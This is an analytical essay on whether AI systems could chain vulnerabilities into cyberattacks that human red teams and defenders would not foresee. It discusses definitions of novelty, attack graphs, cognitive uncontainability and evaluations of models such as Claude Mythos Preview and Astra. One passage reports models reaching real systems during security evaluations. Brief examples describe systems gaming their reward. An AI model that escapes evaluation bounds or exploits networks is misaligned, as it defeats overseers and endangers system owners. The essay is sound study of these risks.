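# Whether AI systems could discover multi-step cyberattacks that human red teams and defenders would not anticipate

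## The claim and its premises

Some security researchers and practitioners claim that AI systems can combine weaknesses in computer systems into multi-step attacks that human testers and defenders would not anticipate. They argue that weaknesses combine in more ways than people can keep track of, while a machine can keep track of many more. The claim matters for security testing because people who design a test can check only the routes they have imagined. If an AI attacker can use other routes, the test cannot show how far the attacker would get, and a good result would give too much reassurance to a company or to an AI developer deciding whether to release a model.

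### Chains of weaknesses

A small museum leaves its yard gate unlocked in the morning for deliveries. The gardener keeps a ladder in the yard, and a curator upstairs opens a window on warm days. The gate leads only to the yard, visitors aren't supposed to go near the ladder, and nobody can reach the window from the ground. But on a warm morning, an intruder could walk through the gate, take the ladder and climb in through the window. A guard who inspected each of the three separately would find nothing wrong, and nobody on the staff has a reason to think about them together.

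A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or an error in a system's set-up, that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. An attack chain is a sequence of steps in which each step makes the next possible and the last reaches the attacker's goal. Many practitioners call this an "attack path". *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026), an article from SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping such paths, distinguishes a vulnerability, where an attacker can get in, from a path, which is what the attacker can reach from there.

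The steps in a multi-step attack need not exploit serious flaws. Help Net Security's *How AI is reshaping attack path analysis* describes low-severity problems that seem insignificant until someone sees that they open a path to a whole network. A step need not even involve an error. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* describes a case in which every setting is valid, but an employee with few privileges reaches sensitive data through an AI assistant because the assistant runs on the credentials of whoever built it.

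Organisations look for attack chains by paying people to attack their systems. A red team attacks a system as a real adversary would, to show its owner where it is weak. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and prove vulnerabilities within a limited time and a narrower scope. Most AI systems that now do similar work are agents, which are language models that run tools and commands in a loop to reach a goal.

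Lateral movement means going from one machine to another inside a network. *The Offensive Frontier*, a 2026 report from the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, lists it as one of seven stages of an attack, which begin with reconnaissance and end with control of the target. Lateral reasoning means combining facts or weaknesses from areas that people usually consider separately. An attacker can do either without the other, for example by moving through fifty machines with the most familiar method, or by reasoning laterally about a single program without leaving the machine it runs on.

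### Five premises

The argument for the claim, and for worrying about it, needs five premises.

1. Real systems allow more attack chains than people can examine. The section "Whether the number of combinations defeats people" tests this, including the possibility that people do not need to examine every chain to block most of them.

2. AI systems can examine more of these chains, or different ones. This does not follow from the size of the problem, since a space too large for people may be too large for machines as well. "Capture-the-flag tests" has the evidence from security puzzles, and "AI agents and human testers on the same systems" has the direct comparisons.

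3. Some of what AI systems find lies outside what red teams and defenders would foresee. "What it means for an attack to be unanticipated" supplies the definition that this premise needs, and "Flaws and exploit chains found in real software" the cases.

4. AI systems can carry such chains out against defended systems. Seeing a route on paper is a long way from getting to the end of it while alarms go off. "Simulated company networks" covers the tests of this.

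5. Failing to foresee the route leaves defenders exposed. It may not: a locked inner door stops a burglar whichever way the burglar came in. "Attacks in the wild and what defenders need to foresee" tests this premise.

Whether defenders anticipated an attack is a separate question from how much harm it does. An AI system could discover a chain of steps that nobody had foreseen and still be stopped by a control, which would prove the claim right even though no one was harmed. It could also do enormous damage with attacks that every defender had foreseen but not prevented. Much of the public argument about AI and hacking conflates these two situations. The section "How capability and novelty are measured" covers whether existing tests can distinguish them.

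### Schneier's essay

The best-known early statement of the claim is *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier that predates the models people now have in mind. It defines a hack as something a system allows but which is "unintended and unanticipated by its designers". The definition covers any system of rules, and the essay's clearest example of a multi-step hack comes from tax law. American technology companies used a combination of Irish and Dutch subsidiaries, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", to move profits to places with little or no tax. The loophole came from the interaction of several countries' laws. Schneier contrasts it with a typing error in the American tax law of 2017 that left bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. The error was a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less tax.

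The essay supports the first premise by pointing to the complexity of software and tax law. Windows 10 has about 50 million lines of code. American tax law runs to about 2,600 pages, or 70,000 with regulations and rulings. Schneier writes that much of the complexity in both lies in how the parts interact, and that interacting rules can have consequences nobody intended.

*The Coming AI Hackers* makes two arguments for the second premise. The first is that people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, which psychologists call "the magical number seven plus or minus two", while AI systems have no comparable limit. The second is that people fill in the unstated parts of a task from context and common sense, so whole classes of solutions never occur to them. A machine that lacks the context is not restricted in this way. In one of Schneier's examples, a programmer rewarded a robot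 vacuum cleaner for not hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because the back had no sensors. Another example is the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which, in Schneier's account, no human would have chosen.

The capacity argument is weaker than it looks because people don't attack or defend large networks from memory. They use notes, diagrams and scanning software, so the fair comparison is between a machine and a person with these tools. The framing argument is harder to dismiss, but its examples come from board games, simulations and household gadgets. Schneier conceded most of this. He wrote that before an AI system can find a new hack, someone must put the rules into a form a computer can use, set a goal, and supply feedback on progress. Go meets these conditions easily, but ice hockey doesn't, and Schneier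 doubted that an AI system could have come up with the curved stick, which would take an understanding of players' bodies and aerodynamics as well as the rulebook. He called a world full of AI hackers "still a science-fiction problem", though mainly one for the near future.

Computer networks are much closer to Go than to hockey. Software is already in a form that computers can use, and an attack usually either works or fails. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave this as a reason why AI suits attackers. A working exploit gives a clear signal of success, which automated tools handle well, whereas defensive work often has no clear end state. Schneier's conditions therefore hold better for hacking computers than for most of the social systems that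 were his main subject.

Schneier's essay also described a 2016 hacking contest for automated systems run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. A hundred teams entered, and seven finalists had ten hours to attack one another's software and repair their own. A system called Mayhem won, then entered the human contest at the DEF CON hacker convention and came last. Schneier guessed that machines would routinely beat the human teams in less than a decade.

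He also expected defenders to gain in the end. A software company could run the same tools on its own code and fix the flaws they found before release. The dangerous period would be the transition, while old code that nobody can fix is still in use.

### The claim in 2026

In May 2026, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) returned to the thesis. Anthropic, an AI company, had by then developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding flaws in software. Schneier predicted that the flood of vulnerabilities such models were finding would be followed by a similar flood in other systems of rules. Two months later, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) focused mainly on people who can now carry out attacks without understanding them. It responded to a joint warning from the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence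 alliance of five English-speaking countries. Schneier noted that professionals had been giving all of the agencies' advice for years, if not decades. If that advice still works, it counts against the fifth premise, because measures such as exposing fewer systems to the internet protect against routes nobody has thought of as well as familiar ones.

Practitioners have tried to state the argument more exactly. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry association, puts the first two premises into a formula for the chance that an attacker reaches a given objective:

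P(breach) = 1 − ∏<sub>paths</sub> (1 − ∏<sub>layers</sub> b<sub>k</sub>)

Here b<sub>k</sub> is the chance that an attacker gets past defensive layer k, and ∏ means "multiply together". The attacker must get past every layer on a path, so the chances multiply. If a path has three layers that each fail one time in ten, an attack along it succeeds one time in a thousand. But the attacker needs only one path to succeed, and with a hundred such paths the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. Adding layers lowers that chance, but every new system a company connects tends to add several paths, which raises it. Attackers used to choose between studying one organisation closely and trying thousands carelessly. The paper argues that AI lets them attack thousands with nearly the quality of close study.

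The paper presents the model as conceptual. Its probabilities are illustrative, and the formula treats paths as independent when in practice they share passwords, machines and controls. That sharing can help a defender, since one measure may close many paths at once. The formula also counts paths whether or not anyone foresaw them, so it shows why defenders lose but not that they lose to attacks they didn't anticipate. In the paper's worked example, the attacker can either break into a well-defended database, where the odds of success are negligible, or trick a developer into giving up access from a personal computer, where they are about 1 in 2,200. The attacker takes the second route, which would not surprise a red team.

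Also in 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton reported that a leading AI model could carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. This supports the fourth premise, though Booz Allen sells cyber defence and would benefit commercially from the finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the ability to devise and execute "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" as one of two alternative conditions for the "Critical" threshold in its safety rules. The company judged that its model Astra had met this threshold. By November the idea was familiar enough to be the headline of Molige's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* (2026).

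### The sceptics' opening position

Sceptics accept that AI changes attacks but dispute that it does so by inventing new ones. Even SpecterOps, whose business depends on attack paths, wrote in April that the difficulty for defenders was tempo, because more people can do useful offensive work with less time and expertise, without every attacker having to become sophisticated. A commentary in Washington Technology (2026) went further and argued that the AI arms race is real but that what hurts most organisations is still the abuse of stolen credentials and targeted phishing. Incidents involving the models themselves give this some support. Martin reported that in most cases where models reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, they did so by basic means.

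*AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an essay from the American security consultancy TrustedSec, makes the fullest sceptical case. "Noclip" is a video game cheat that lets a player walk through walls, and the essay argues that AI gives attackers no such power. A control that blocks a program still blocks it however many attempts a model makes, and a better prompt cannot give a machine a connection it lacks to another part of the network. Attackers must also be able to reach a vulnerability to use it, and many flaws sit behind logins, internal networks or settings that almost nobody uses. AI does make it easy to keep trying attack routes that people already understand, so failure matters less, even though most attempts still fail.

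TrustedSec nevertheless concedes that few organisations have one continuous defence. Most have fifteen years of overlapping products, exceptions and half-finished projects, with gaps between controls, and AI makes those gaps easier to find. The essay's main example is an attack chain in WordPress, website software with some half a billion installations. One researcher using an AI model found the chain in the core of the program, which people had examined for over twenty years. TrustedSec denies that the model found anything a human could not have found, but the model did connect several unrelated weaknesses into one working route. It also searched where people had not, because people concentrate on the parts of a program they already expect to be interesting. The third premise could therefore be true without superhuman insight.

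Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reached a similar position from the defender's side. *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities and that Firefox 150 fixed them. Mozilla says "an elite human researcher" could have found all of them, and it rejects the forecast that future models will find kinds of flaw that humans can't understand. It argues that programmers build software like Firefox in modules so that people can reason about it, which limits its complexity. A footnote acknowledges that code written with AI might one day become impossible for humans to understand.

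This is strong evidence about single flaws in one carefully built program. It applies less well to company networks like those TrustedSec describes, which grew over years without anyone designing the whole to be understandable. The 271 flaws were still in the browser when the model analyzed it, despite years of work by a security team that Mozilla justifiably considers among the most serious in the industry. People could have found these flaws but had not, so whether they count as unanticipated depends on how the word is defined.

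## What it means for an attack to be unanticipated

An attack chain is unanticipated if a named group of people, given stated time and information, did not foresee it and would not have foreseen it. An attack that meets only the first condition is unanticipated in a weak sense, and one that meets both is unanticipated in a strong sense. Test plans, reports and lists of known problems can show that a group did not foresee an attack, but they cannot establish the strong sense because they don't show what the group would have foreseen if an AI system had not found the attack first.

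The 271 flaws in Firefox were unanticipated in the weak sense, because Mozilla's security team had not found them. Mozilla said an elite researcher could have found them all, but this does not settle whether they were unanticipated in the strong sense, because researchers might still have missed flaws they were able to find.

### By whom, in what time and in how much detail

The group that fails to anticipate an attack might be the designers of a test, a hired red team, the defenders of a system, or every expert in the world. Researchers at the security company Forescout used AI models to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, software that shows a login page to people joining a public Wi-Fi network. The researchers had missed one of the four in an earlier manual analysis. That flaw was unanticipated by one team in one round of work, a modest claim but one the team could check.

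A claim that no expert would anticipate an attack is much harder to check. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden met the same difficulty in her research on creativity. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Boden (1994) points out in *Precis of The creative mind* that people are often wrong about historical firsts, because historians keep discovering earlier cases and because evidence survives largely by accident. The problem must be worse in computer security, since spies and criminals deliberately hide their best methods.

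Patent law uses an imaginary person as its standard, requiring that an invention not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art". Boden mentions a silicon chip, designed by an AI program in the early 1980s, that received a patent under this rule. The equivalent for attacks would be a competent tester with ordinary training and tools who works on the same target.

Whether people would anticipate an attack depends on their time and information as much as their skill. With unlimited time, they might find any chain they can understand, so "would not have foreseen" means little without a time limit. A red team that has two weeks and starts from outside the network may miss a route that the company's own administrators could easily have described.

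Finally, a definition of "unanticipated" must specify the level of detail at which an attack is described. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps three linked catalogues that illustrate the range. One records particular flaws in particular products, another lists the types of mistake behind them, and the third, CAPEC, describes common methods of attack. The *CAPEC Glossary* divides these attack patterns into three levels: a general approach, a specific technique, and a technique worked out from start to finish against a particular technology. The most detailed patterns often chain together several techniques from the middle level, so a defender can know every technique in a chain without having foreseen the chain.

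Whether an attack counts as unanticipated depends on how specifically it is described. Every defender expects that somebody will one day exploit a flaw in some program, so almost every attack is anticipated in that broad sense, but almost none is anticipated in full detail because nobody writes down in advance the exact steps an intruder will take. A sensible level of detail lies somewhere in between, and one way to choose it is to ask how much the defenders would have needed to know about the attack to do something different.

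Each of these choices predictably makes a claim stronger or weaker. If a large group given a year did not foresee the general kind of attack, then no smaller group with less time foresaw the exact chain. A claim that one team missed one exact chain in one week is easy to prove but supports very little else, because a larger group with more time might have foreseen that chain, or at least the general kind of attack.

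### Undetected, unfixed, unplanted and unlikely

Defenders can anticipate an attack and still fail to detect it, prevent it or take it seriously. If a thief walks through a museum's front door at night and no alarm sounds, the attack is undetected, but museums buy alarms because they expect thieves to try the front door. If the head of security asked for the gardener's ladder to be locked away and nobody did it, the weakness was anticipated but not fixed. If the staff discussed the ladder and decided that no thief would bother to use it, they anticipated the attack but judged it unlikely.

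The term "unplanted" applies only to tests. Suppose a museum hires a tester and hides a spare key for the tester to find, but the tester climbs in through a window instead. That route is unplanted, though the staff may already have known about it.

An attack can also be new without being hard to foresee. Boden points out that an English speaker can produce a sentence nobody has ever uttered just by following ordinary grammar, without being creative. Most attack chains are new in this way, because no two companies have the same machines arranged in the same way. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which compares research ideas from AI agents and from people, scores each idea separately for its distance from earlier work and for how far it is from obvious. An idea's distance from earlier work does not determine how obvious it is.

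### Three grades of novelty

Unanticipated attacks differ in how far they depart from what people already knew. The smallest departure is a new combination of known weaknesses, as when the museum's staff knew about the gate, the ladder and the window but had never put them together. A larger departure is a new flaw of a known kind, such as an unnoticed crack in the basement window's latch, since people know that latches crack. The largest is a new kind of technique. When a thief first copied a key from a photograph, every key on a guard's belt became a weakness that no earlier inspection could have listed.

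Most of the published AI discoveries are new flaws of known kinds. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that most documented cases are memory-safety flaws, such as a program reading beyond the end of its allotted memory. AI systems find these most easily because a crash or an automatic checker confirms them with almost no effort. Mosk compared a selected group of large American firms, which Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in the spring of 2026, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms bar from its models.

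Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access roughly doubled their disclosures of memory-safety flaws. Their disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much. The model is therefore also useful for finding flaws that require some understanding of what a program is for. But a missing permission check is a familiar kind of mistake, and Mosk sorted the flaws by existing categories, so the method would not have revealed a new kind even if the model had found one.

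The grades are easy to confuse in policy, as in the "novel strategies" condition of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. To explain the danger, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives two examples of novel operations, new zero-days and new methods of command-and-control (the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines). A new zero-day is usually a new flaw of a known kind, whereas a new command-and-control method might be a new kind of technique. OpenAI describes such operations as "unpredictable and scarce", but the threshold does not specify to whom a strategy must be new.

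In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The announcement did not distinguish between the threshold's two conditions, novel strategies and zero-day exploits, so it is weak evidence that Astra had invented a novel strategy.

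### Boden's three forms of creativity

The three grades resemble Boden's three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking with its own rules. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have described benzene correctly until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was a ring.

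A chain of known weaknesses looks combinational, a new flaw of a known kind looks exploratory, and a new kind of technique looks transformational. The benzene example fits security especially well because an attack can be possible before anyone thinks of it, just as benzene was a ring before Kekulé thought of it. In both cases, the discovery changes people's idea of what is possible. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which turns Boden's forms of creativity into search procedures for language models, similarly defines transformation as a change in the rules or assumptions that determine which solutions are allowed.

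Attack chains fit the idea of combinational creativity only loosely. Combinational creativity works by association, and a poetic image needs only to be apt. An attack chain has to work, with each step supplying exactly what the next one requires, so it is more like a grammatical sentence than a metaphor. Finding one is therefore partly exploration.

This difference also limits how far one of Boden's predictions applies to hacking. In 2009 she considered combination the hardest of the three forms for computers, because they could produce new combinations endlessly but lacked the knowledge of the world needed to pick out the valuable ones. She made an exception for tightly constrained settings, and hacking is often such a setting because an attacker can try a combination and see whether it works.

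There is also no firm line between exploration and transformation. Boden admits this, since even a trivial change to a rule makes something possible that was not possible before. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins has argued that transformation is only exploration one level up. In security, whether an attack counts as a new kind of technique or a variant of an old one depends partly on how finely the catalogue divides techniques.

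*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) questions whether Boden's scheme still suits AI, given that she built it around human creators and AI systems now produce work in enormous volume. Its central question is whether their output is real conceptual change or sophisticated recombination at scale. Defenders have less reason than philosophers to care about the answer, because an attack that gets into a system is equally bad whether it recombines existing ideas or introduces a new one.

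### Cognitive uncontainability

Boden's forms and the three grades classify ideas, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, proposed a term for the agents that have them. His *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain, relative to us, when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds and can't make precise predictions about what it can and cannot do. In a chess game, a strong program is uncontainable for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might play. The same program is easily containable in the wider world, since the novice knows it won't physically tip the board over.

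The argument for expecting this in computer networks depends on the idea of a rich domain. Another Arbital entry, *Rich domain*, gives two conditions. The space of strategies must be too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and what people know about how the domain works must not let them easily set absolute limits on what can happen in it. Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition, so even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The Internet is among the richest domains, just below the real world as a whole. In such a domain, people can't list everything an agent might do or rule out the options they missed, so an agent that searches well may succeed with one of those.

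Yudkowsky gives two reasons why we might fail to anticipate an agent's strategies. The first is that the agent may be more capable than we are. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves. The second is that an agent less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching parts of the strategy space that people handle badly.

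The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two experiments whose results the researchers did not anticipate. In one, simulated creatures were supposed to learn to walk, but the fittest grew tall and fell over, because the programmer had scored them on speed over the ground. In the other, researchers trying to evolve oscillating sensors ended up with a radio antenna, partly because there was a computer monitor nearby. Neither system was cleverer than the people who built it. Similarly, an AI system could discover cyberattacks that red teams and defenders would not anticipate, even if most professional hackers were better at hacking than the system.

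Yudkowsky also describes a strong form, in which the agent knows facts that we don't. People in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to run river water over the surfaces, but they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the physics to see why it would work. Mozilla's argument that people can understand every flaw in Firefox counts against the strong form but not the ordinary one, since an attack that nobody thought of can still be easy to understand afterwards.

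People can assert cognitive uncontainability without testing it. If a model attacks a network by a familiar route, a believer can reply that it has not yet needed an unfamiliar one. If the model fails, the believer can reply that the next one may be smarter. The boundaries of the domain can also move. Yudkowsky's perfect tic-tac-toe player is containable until it turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the Internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Its options then turn out, "in retrospect", to have included the outside world. *Rich domain* advises readers to assume that a smarter intelligence could exploit the tiniest loophole in their reasoning. This is sound advice for an engineer who wants a safety margin, but the assumption is not evidence that a smarter intelligence could do this.

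The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy counts uncontainability among the impossibility results of AI safety. He relates it to Rice's theorem, according to which no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem applies to all programs, including accounting software, and can't be used to predict whether a given model will surprise a given red team. Testing that would require specifying the network's boundaries and the red team, and having the team's members write down the attacks they expect before the model starts.

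Even in a rich domain, people can sometimes identify limits on what is possible. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no amount of intelligence can overcome the limits in some domains, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain. Networks have more ordinary limits, as in TrustedSec's example of a machine that has no connection to the next one. Like a chess novice, a defender may be unable to predict the next move but still be quite sure that some moves are impossible.

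### Four test cases

If a model ignores the planted route and takes another, its attack is unplanted but not necessarily unanticipated. If the designers of the test saw that route and left it open, they anticipated it. If they tried to close every route but their own, the attack is unanticipated in the weak sense, relative to the designers and the time they spent on the test. The strong sense would require more, for instance that a separate team with the same time would also have missed it. Many shortcuts would probably not meet that requirement, because a forgotten password is one of the first things a tester looks for. In a simulated network with no planted route, such as the one described under "Simulated company networks", every successful attack is unplanted, so the term doesn't distinguish one from another.

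If a flaw was on a list of known problems but nobody had fixed it, the defenders had still anticipated it, so an attack that uses only that flaw is not unanticipated in either sense. An attack that chains the flaw with other steps might still be unanticipated, if the flaw went unfixed because nobody saw what it would let an attacker do next.

Mosk faced a version of this case when the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms'. The extra flaws might have been new discoveries or a backlog the firms had known about for months. Firms reserve an identifier for a flaw before they publish it, so flaws from a backlog should show a long gap between the two dates. Instead, the median gap fell from 75 days to 22, and only flaws with a gap of under three months became more numerous. A firm may wait to reserve the identifier until it has a fix, so a short gap doesn't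 prove a recent discovery. But the number of flaws the average firm credited to its own staff also rose from about 4 a month to 32, and both findings suggest that the firms learned something new.

*When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack called the HTTP/2 Bomb, named after a protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange data. Another firm, Calif, found it with OpenAI's coding agent Codex by chaining techniques that were about ten years old and that researchers had not connected. If Radware is right about the history, the chain was unanticipated in the weak sense, although the individual techniques were already known.

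The ten years are also evidence for the strong sense, but only to the extent that people were looking. Whether an attack counts as unanticipated depends too on which people the AI system is compared with. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), successful attacks often combine the work of several specialists into one chain, while AI agents can draw connections across all of those specialities. An expert on browsers and an expert on operating systems might each miss a chain that they would find together. Comparing an AI system with either expert alone would then make the chain seem unanticipated, even though a mixed team would have found it.

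If an AI system finds an attack chain a month before a person would have, the chain is unanticipated in the weak sense, because nobody had found it yet. Whether it is also unanticipated in the strong sense depends on how long people have to look. It is for a red team with two weeks, but not for defenders with three months. In either case, an attacker can do a lot of damage with a month's head start.

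People and AI systems often seem to look for the same flaws. Mosk estimates that outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They had no access to the model but now had to compete with it. Outsiders' reports to the Glasswing firms still roughly tripled overall, mostly because of newcomers, so the flaws had not run out. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, took a small overlap in findings as a sign that many organisations are independently scanning the same open-source software. The section "How capability and novelty are measured" covers studies of how often two parties find the same flaw.

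The strong claim, that human experts would not have anticipated an attack, can't be tested directly because nobody can observe what they would have done without the AI system. Asking them afterwards is unreliable because a good attack tends to look obvious in hindsight. A fairer test would give a second group the same target, time and information without showing them the attack chain, but it could still only estimate what the original group would have done.

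Mosk argues that finding a flaw is valuable to defenders only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. The Glasswing firms disclosed far more flaws after the launch, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. This suggests that attackers had not yet found most of the additional flaws when the firms disclosed them, but it doesn't show how long attackers would have taken to find them.

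## Whether the number of combinations defeats people

Nobody has to examine attack chains one at a time, and ordinary software has been tracking them for more than twenty years. The rapid growth in the number of chains therefore doesn't by itself prove the first two premises, that there are too many for people to examine and that AI systems can examine more or different ones.

### Fifty weaknesses

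Suppose a network has 50 weaknesses and an attacker uses five of them, one after another, without repeating any. The attacker has 50 choices for the first step, 49 for the second and so on, so the number of possible chains is

50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 = 254,251,200

A person who spent one second on each possible chain of five weaknesses would need about eight years to check them all. But nearly all of these chains fail because one step does not lead to the next. Finding the chains that work only requires knowing which weaknesses lead directly to which others, and there are at most 50 × 49 = 2,450 such links. A person could check these in about 41 minutes at one second each, and a program could check them immediately. If each weakness leads to only three others, at most 50 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 4,050 chains of five can work.

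Some steps require two weaknesses at once, as when the museum intruder needed both the ladder and the open window. With 50 weaknesses, there are 58,800 ways for a pair to make a third usable, which is still a small number for a program to check. The count becomes unmanageable only if a step might need any number of weaknesses together and nobody knows which.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a map of which weaknesses or positions in a network lead to which others. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler used one to find the attack paths that were most likely to succeed or required the least from the attacker. Red teams were still drawing such graphs by hand in 2002, when Sheyner and colleagues described the work in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* as tedious, error-prone, and impractical for graphs of more than a hundred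 nodes.

Sheyner and colleagues described a network as a set of facts, such as which programs each machine runs, which machines can connect and what access the attacker has. They described each possible attack step as a rule with conditions and effects. They then used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated requirement. Ordinary model checkers stop at the first violation, so the researchers modified theirs to produce a graph of every attack the rules allowed.

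The method became much slower on larger problems. It took about five seconds for a network with two target machines and four kinds of attack step. When the researchers added two machines and four kinds of step, it took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried the same tool on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each (50 in total) and got a graph with 10 million links. The graphs grew so large because each node described the state of the entire network. Fifty facts that can each be true or false allow about a million billion states, and two attacks that differ only in the order of unrelated steps pass through different states.

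*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) avoids this by assuming that an attacker never loses a capability already gained, a property called monotonicity. The order of unrelated steps then doesn't matter, and a program only has to keep one list of what the attacker can obtain. The list starts with what the attacker already has, and each round adds everything one step away, until a round adds nothing new. With A facts and E possible steps, there can be at most A rounds, each with at most A × E checks, so the work grows no faster than A² × E. The network that had taken 5,948 nodes to represent now took at most 229.

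The monotonicity assumption is not strictly true. Some attack steps crash the program they exploit, and others use up a connection that a later step needs. Ammann and colleagues argued that a clever attacker can usually restart the program or switch between connections. Their laboratory had spent over a year encoding attacks from penetration testers' training sessions without finding a case that fitted the assumption worse than these. But they deliberately left out attackers who get caught, who can lose everything at once. The assumption therefore works well for finding which routes exist but is little help in judging whether an attacker would reach the end of one on a defended network.

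Later tools made the analysis fast. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) combined 24 general rules about attacks with the output of vulnerability scanners, and analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds on a desktop computer. The 2006 version drew complete attack graphs for networks of 1,000 machines.

Finding the smallest set of attack steps that a defender must prevent to block every route through these graphs is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. A small set is easy to find, and it is usually enough for defenders even if it isn't the smallest. In the smallest network that Sheyner and colleagues tested, three of the four kinds of step were necessary on every route, so preventing any one of those three would have stopped the attacker.

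The number of chains therefore does not support the claim by itself. People without tools would lose track of the chains, but tools for this are more than two decades old and contain no language models. Sheyner and colleagues hoped that theirs would discover "new, unexpected attacks", since model checkers had already found unknown bugs in hardware. A complete graph may well contain a chain that nobody had considered, but every step in it must be one that someone wrote into the rules.

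### Lists and graphs

Many practitioners believe that attackers see these connections and defenders don't. The usual source is John Lambert's Microsoft post *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* (2015), which said attackers would win as long as this remained true. Lambert argued that defenders keep inventories of machines and protect the important ones, while attackers look for machines whose users or administrators also have access to something more valuable. An attacker can therefore reach a well-protected server through a poorly protected computer that someone uses to administer it.

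The maxim was already out of date as a description of what defenders could do. Researchers had been building attack graphs for defenders since the 1990s. A year after the post, Andy Robbins and two colleagues released BloodHound, a free program that maps attack routes through company networks. Robbins wrote in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that it finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks by hand, and that both attack consultants and defenders use it. Lambert also conceded in his post that defenders can have the upper hand, because they can have full information about their network while attackers must study it piece by piece.

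The maxim has held up better as a description of habit. Ten years later, in *Changing the physics of cyber defense* (2025), Lambert wrote that most defenders still work with data in tables. This is one experienced person's impression, published by a company that sells security products, but it is plausible. If it is right, many organisations fail to anticipate attack chains that a free program would have shown them. An AI system that found such a chain would surprise those defenders, even though a conventional tool could have found it too.

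### Links that nobody has recorded

The harder part of building an attack graph is knowing which links exist. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found that many tools needed people to enter the conditions and effects of each attack step by hand, which could take ten minutes to several hours per step. The tools also needed data on which machines could connect to which others. That depends on firewalls with hundreds or thousands of rules, and a scan from one address tests only a few of them, so it can badly underestimate what an attacker could reach.

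Automation has only partly solved this. MulVAL could analyze 84% of the flaws in a public list for one version of Linux, but not flaws whose only effect was to leak or alter data. According to *Graphene* (2023), earlier programs used hard-coded rules of thumb and keyword matching to determine which flaws connect. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) warns that programs built on fixed templates can produce incomplete graphs if they have too few templates, and that users must update the templates themselves.

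Other links come from people's behaviour. Lambert's 2015 post describes someone who uses the same password in two parts of a network that are supposed to be separate. The password connects them, but no network diagram shows the connection. Networks also change often, so a graph that was complete one month may have gaps the next. InformIT's *Proactive Intrusion Prevention and Response via Attack Graphs* gives these frequent changes as one reason security work is so prone to error.

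### Counting unknown flaws

An ordinary attack graph also leaves out zero-days, because nobody can enter a flaw that nobody knows about. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, proposed a way to allow for them. They assumed that defenders cannot tell which unknown flaws are likely to exist, and counted how many different ones an attacker would need. For a target *a*, the measure is

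k(a) = min<sub>q</sub> (number of distinct zero-days used in q)

where *q* stands for any attack chain that ends at *a*. A zero-day that works on several machines counts once. If k is 0, an attacker can reach the target with known vulnerabilities alone.

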